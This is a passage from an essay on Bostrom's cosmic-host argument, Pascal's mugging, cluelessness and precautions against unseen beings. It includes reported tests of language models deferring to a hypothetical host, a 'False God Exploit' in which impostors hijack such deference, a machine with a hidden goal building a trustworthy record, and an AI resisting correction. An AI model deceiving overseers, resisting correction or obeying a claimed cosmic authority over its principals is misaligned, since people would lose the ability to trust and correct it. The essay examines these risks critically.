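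He also thinks the host may want humans to build superintelligence, because a superintelligence would be better than people at working out the norms and acting on them. If so, the host would probably dislike any delay that raised the chance of nobody ever building one. A leading company that paused for six months to check its safety measures would be less of a concern than a worldwide six-month ban, since support could grow until the ban became permanent.

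This is the most doubtful part of the argument. A host that feared rivals might prefer a permanent ban on superintelligence, and one that cared about character might prefer humans to spend a century getting it right. Bostrom says a century is negligible on an astronomical timescale and that it is very unclear whether building superintelligence sooner would make it more agreeable to the host.

### What cosmic norms would require

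A critique published in 2026, *What can we say about the cosmic host*, finds a ladder of five assumptions behind Bostrom's argument:

1. Rationality as humans understand it is a useful guide to how superintelligences and advanced aliens behave.
2. At least some of them can coordinate on a large scale.
3. They have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole.
4. Some of these preferences give humans moral or prudential reasons to act.
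5. A superintelligence could discover what the preferences are.

Each assumption depends on the ones before it. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the earlier ones, there would be about a 17% chance that all five are true.

The critique describes three ways norms could form. Civilisations in contact might develop rules by trading, negotiating or fighting. But two civilisations 10,000 light-years apart would wait 20,000 years for a reply, and neither could easily check what the other was doing deep inside its territory. If one side were far stronger, its rules would be closer to domination than to norms, which last because several parties expect one another to comply. Humans would have a prudential reason to obey such rules, but a much weaker moral one.

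A strong civilisation might instead influence others without governing them, as powerful countries often do. This would be attractive only if influencing them took fewer resources than conquering them.

Civilisations that never make contact could coordinate only if they reasoned alike. In one thought experiment, two copies of the same program are in separate rooms, and each can either keep $1 or give it up so that the other receives $10. Because the copies are identical, they make the same choice, so they end up with $10 each if they give and $1 each if they don't. Some philosophers conclude that the program should give, although neither copy can affect the other's choice. The case for giving weakens as the two become less alike, so this kind of cooperation is least likely to work with beings whose minds humans could never understand.

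Advanced civilisations may also have no shared norms yet. They might hide, lie dormant or take no interest in one another, and humans might be among the first.

### Early tests on language models

*ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, a follow-up post by the same author, describes tests of whether language models would take a cosmic host seriously. (ECL stands for "evidential cooperation in large worlds", the kind of cooperation the two programs could manage, and ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) The models read 30 stories based on science fiction and myth, and chose between helping humans, reducing suffering and following the host's wishes. In some tests they first read a "constitution", a statement of principles that assumed either a 10% or a 90% chance that a host exists.

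Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed the host in 18% of cases without a constitution, 35% with the 90% version and about 3% with the 10% version. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 hardly changed, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 followed the host less often after reading the 90% version. Gemini changed more, by 25 percentage points, when the constitution left out aliens and simulations and kept only the reasoning about how similar agents should choose. This suggests that Gemini was not just responding to exotic vocabulary. But that version also left out a strict rule about preventing suffering, which could explain part of the change.

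The results are preliminary. The author ran most tests only three times, and a change of 17 percentage points over 30 stories is about five stories. Language models wrote both the stories and the constitutions. The tested models read the constitutions but were not trained on them. When Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro with version 3.1, the effect of the 90% constitution fell to 12 points. The tests measure how certain models respond to an idea, so they cannot show whether a host exists or what it would want.

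For the post, models also discussed Bostrom's paper with one another. In one discussion, Gemini described a "False God Exploit", the danger that others could exploit an AI's deference to a cosmic host, for example by pretending to speak for the host to gain control of the AI. This is a practical objection to Bostrom's advice whether or not a host exists.

### Pascal's mugging

A being that claims cosmic powers could exploit people too, if they multiply tiny probabilities by enormous rewards. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging", after Blaise Pascal's argument that it is worth betting on God's existence because the possible reward is infinite. In the version by Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, the mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers Pascal a deal instead:

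1. Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him.
2. The mugger says he has magical powers and will repay Pascal tomorrow with 1,000 quadrillion happy days (10¹⁸).
3. Pascal thinks the chance that this is true is 1 in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶).
4. The expected reward is 10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹⁶, or 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over his wallet.

A machine could make the same mistake. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* describes a case in which someone tells a paperclip-maximizing AI that they control the universe and will destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale unless it gives them a few resources. The AI might hand over the resources if it thought there was even a one in a trillion chance that this was true.

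One response is to stop ranking options by expected value. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) proposes a rule based on stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of benefit and a better chance of reaching at least one. In Pascal's mugging, paying the mugger gives Pascal a better chance of an enormous reward, but keeping the wallet gives him a better chance of being no worse off tomorrow. If this decision is considered in isolation, neither option dominates, so Pascal may keep his wallet.

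Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, keep expected value reasoning and reply that there could be many muggers. Another stranger might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days for refusing the first. Pascal has no reason to think this less likely than the mugger's story, so the two possibilities cancel out. He overlooked the second possibility only because nobody mentioned it. They add that the mugger's request is evidence against his claim, since someone with such powers would have little need for Pascal's wallet.

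This symmetry reply does not allow people to ignore every small chance. Stepping away from a violent stranger reduces the risk of being hit, and it creates no equal risk that would cancel the benefit. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a harder case, in which the mugger appeals to small but realistic chances that everyday actions will affect humanity's distant future. Hiller and Hasan think that at least some of these chances cancel out too.

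### When the unknowns cancel

Greaves explains in *Cluelessness* when this sort of reasoning works. If you help an old woman across the road, you delay other people by a few seconds, which can change which children they conceive. One of those children's descendants might become a murderous dictator. But refusing to help could have the same result, and there is no reason to think either choice is more likely to cause it. The unknown effects of the two choices probably differ, but they cancel in expectation, so you can decide based on the effects you can foresee.

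Critics object that treating possibilities as equally likely leads to contradictions. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf. The chance that it is red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if they are red and nine other colours. Greaves accepts that the method needs limits but thinks people cannot do without it. Everyone uses it for a coin they know nothing about, and doctors rely on similar assumptions when they interpret medical trials.

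It does not work when there are serious but different arguments on each side. Bed nets save children from malaria, and the survivors may later have children of their own. The arguments about whether a larger population would be good or bad are complicated, and there is no obvious way to weigh them. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness, and calls the road-crossing case simple cluelessness. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that this distinction fails, and that the problem is therefore worse than Greaves thinks.

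The same two situations can arise with unseen beings. Suppose an act reduces value by one unit, but one possible host would reward it with a million units and another would punish it by taking away a million.

| | Chance of the host that rewards | Chance of the host that punishes | Expected result, including the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason to favour either | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | −1 |
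| Evidence favours the first | 3 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | +19 |
| Conflicting arguments | Between 1 and 3 in 100,000 | Between 1 and 3 in 100,000 | Between −21 and +19 |

In the first row, the hosts' effects cancel out, leaving only the act's downside. In the second, they don't cancel out, and the act is worthwhile. In the third, nobody can say whether the act is worthwhile.

Bostrom's advice falls into all three rows. The idea that the host prefers one particular voting system belongs in the first. His advice to be cooperative arguably belongs in the second, because beings who must live together usually have more reason to reward cooperation than aggression. His suggestion that the host would prefer humans not to delay superintelligence belongs in the third.

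Even the second row is a poor basis for large sacrifices. If the stakes were a trillion units instead of a million, a difference of 1 in 100 billion between the two chances would outweigh the sacrifice, and nobody can estimate such chances that precisely.

DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that anyone who wants to do the most good for everyone cannot tell which strategy is best overall, because people cannot even conceive of many of the futures that matter. The forum post *Cluelessness* adds that even then, people could still have other reasons to act, such as promises they have made or people they love.

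It is therefore sensible to ask what we would give up by following each piece of advice, and whether it would be worth following if no unseen beings existed.

### Better instruments and better minds

Rakić and Katić recommend spending more on astrophysics, space exploration and astrobiology. They expect scientific progress to narrow the gap between humans and superior beings, and to give humans more control over whether and how to make contact. They also think superior beings might be less inclined to harm creatures more like themselves. But superior beings might still be millions of years ahead of humans, and might see a more capable humanity as more of a threat.

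The scientific case for searching is better. The Breakthrough Listen project, which searches for signals from other civilisations, began in 2015 with $100 million for ten years, about 1% of what the James Webb Space Telescope cost. Many telescopes that survey the whole sky would be worth building anyway, because they also find asteroids and unexpected natural events. People could learn more from them at little extra cost by keeping the raw data and searching it for signals that nobody expected.

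Rakić and Katić also want humans to improve themselves cognitively and morally, by traditional methods and by safe drugs or brain stimulation. One traditional method, adding iodine to salt, costs a few cents per person each year. It protects children from brain damage caused by iodine deficiency, so it is worth doing whether or not unseen superintelligences exist.

Drugs and brain stimulation have medical risks and are much less certain to help. Moral enhancement also raises the question of who decides what counts as an improvement. In 2017 Rakić himself argued that compulsory doses of the hormone oxytocin would not make people genuinely more moral. Voluntary research on safe treatments may be worthwhile for medical reasons, but a speculative threat from unseen beings is no reason to lower the usual standards.

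### Faster science, or science in a safer order

Torres wants people to speed up science by any possible means, so that they discover dangers in time. But in the example of the dangerous experiment, the theory that reveals the danger is ten years away and the experiment is six years away. Doubling the speed of all physics would shorten these times to five years and three, so the experiment would still come first and everyone would die. People need to speed up the theory more than the experiment, or postpone the experiment until the theory is ready.

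Speeding up all research also brings dangerous discoveries sooner. Research that mostly helps people detect or prevent harm, such as monitoring sewage for new viruses, has less of this problem. Known diseases alone would be reason enough to fund it.

### Superintelligence as a detector

Torres recommends building a superintelligence because it might recognise dangers that human minds could never grasp. But building one is itself a known danger. By Toby Ord's estimates, all unforeseen human-made risks together are a third as large as the risk from AI, so even a superintelligence that removed every one of them might not be worth the risk.

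The comparison is rough because a superintelligence might also reduce known risks such as pandemics, and people might learn to build one more safely than Ord feared. These are reasons to weigh all the risks and benefits of building one. Protection from inconceivable natural hazards adds very little to the benefits, since humanity's long survival suggests that natural hazards of every kind are rare.

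People would also have to decide whether to believe the machine. Suppose it warned them to shut down a laboratory for a reason no human could understand. They could look at how often it had been right about dangers they could check, but a machine that had a hidden goal that required closing the laboratory might have built up a good record first. A machine that detects inconceivable risks could itself be such a risk, as Torres's own story of a superintelligence that kills everyone illustrates.

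Less capable AI can do some of the same work with less danger. For instance, it could search telescope archives for odd signals, and people could check what it found. It would not help with a hazard that humans could never conceive of.

### Sending messages into space

In 1974 astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope to send a short message towards a star cluster about 25,000 light-years away. Others have since chosen much closer targets, including Luyten's Star in 2017, which is about 12 light-years away. In 2015 a group of scientists and entrepreneurs called for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent more messages. The physicist Stephen Hawking had warned that a visit from aliens might go as badly for humans as Columbus's arrival did for Native Americans.

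Supporters of sending messages, such as Douglas Vakoch, who founded an organisation to do so, reply that any civilisation able to reach the Earth could probably detect it already. The oxygen in the Earth's atmosphere has been a sign of life for about two billion years. They also point out that if every civilisation listens and none transmits, nobody will hear anything.

The first reply is partly right, but it applies mostly to civilisations with much better instruments than ours. Planetary radar has already revealed the Earth in a few directions, but only in brief bursts. A repeated message aimed at a nearby star would be much easier to notice and recognise. It might also provoke beings who already knew about life on the Earth but had taken no interest in it.

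Waiting does little harm, since postponing a message to Luyten's Star by ten years only delays any answer by ten years. Nobody can recall a message once it is sent. A pause would also give more people a say in a decision that affects everyone, and it seems worthwhile even if the danger is very small. It should not cover planetary radar, which helps astronomers work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. The models' discussions of Bostrom's paper also tended to favor silence, but the models were trained on human writing on the subject, so this is hardly independent evidence.

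### Resilience and open options

Some precautions work even when nobody knows what the danger is. Stored food helps people survive a volcanic winter, a nuclear war or an attack on crops by something they never identify. A year's grain for eight billion people, at about 200 kilograms each, would cost roughly $400 billion at $250 a tonne, not counting storage. It would also take more than half of the world's annual harvest, so buying it quickly would raise prices and leave poor people hungry.

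Smaller measures are easier to justify. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Norway, which stores backup seeds from around the world, cost about $9 million to build. Governments could also help remote communities stay self-sufficient and plan how to grow food with little sunlight. Known disasters are reason enough to do all of this, but none of it would stop vacuum decay or a superior mind determined to find every survivor.

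Bostrom also suggests keeping options open by saving some resources until humans can learn what the host thinks or become closer to its equals. People would give up whatever they could have done with those resources in the meantime. Saving makes the most sense for distant galaxies, which nobody can use yet, and the least sense for money that could save lives today.

He recommends considering giving AI goals that limited resources can satisfy. Most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. A machine with similar preferences would have less reason to fight for more resources, so both a cosmic host and humans would find it easier to coexist with. Developers might give up some ambition, but the machine would be safer even if humans were alone in the cosmos.

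Building an AI to follow its own estimate of the host's wishes is much riskier. Rakić and Katić think people might sometimes have a duty to accept extinction. If the AI concluded that the host wanted humans to do so, nobody could check whether it was right. If evidence of a host ever appeared, people could teach an AI about it as long as they could still correct that AI, but one that already put the host first might not let them.
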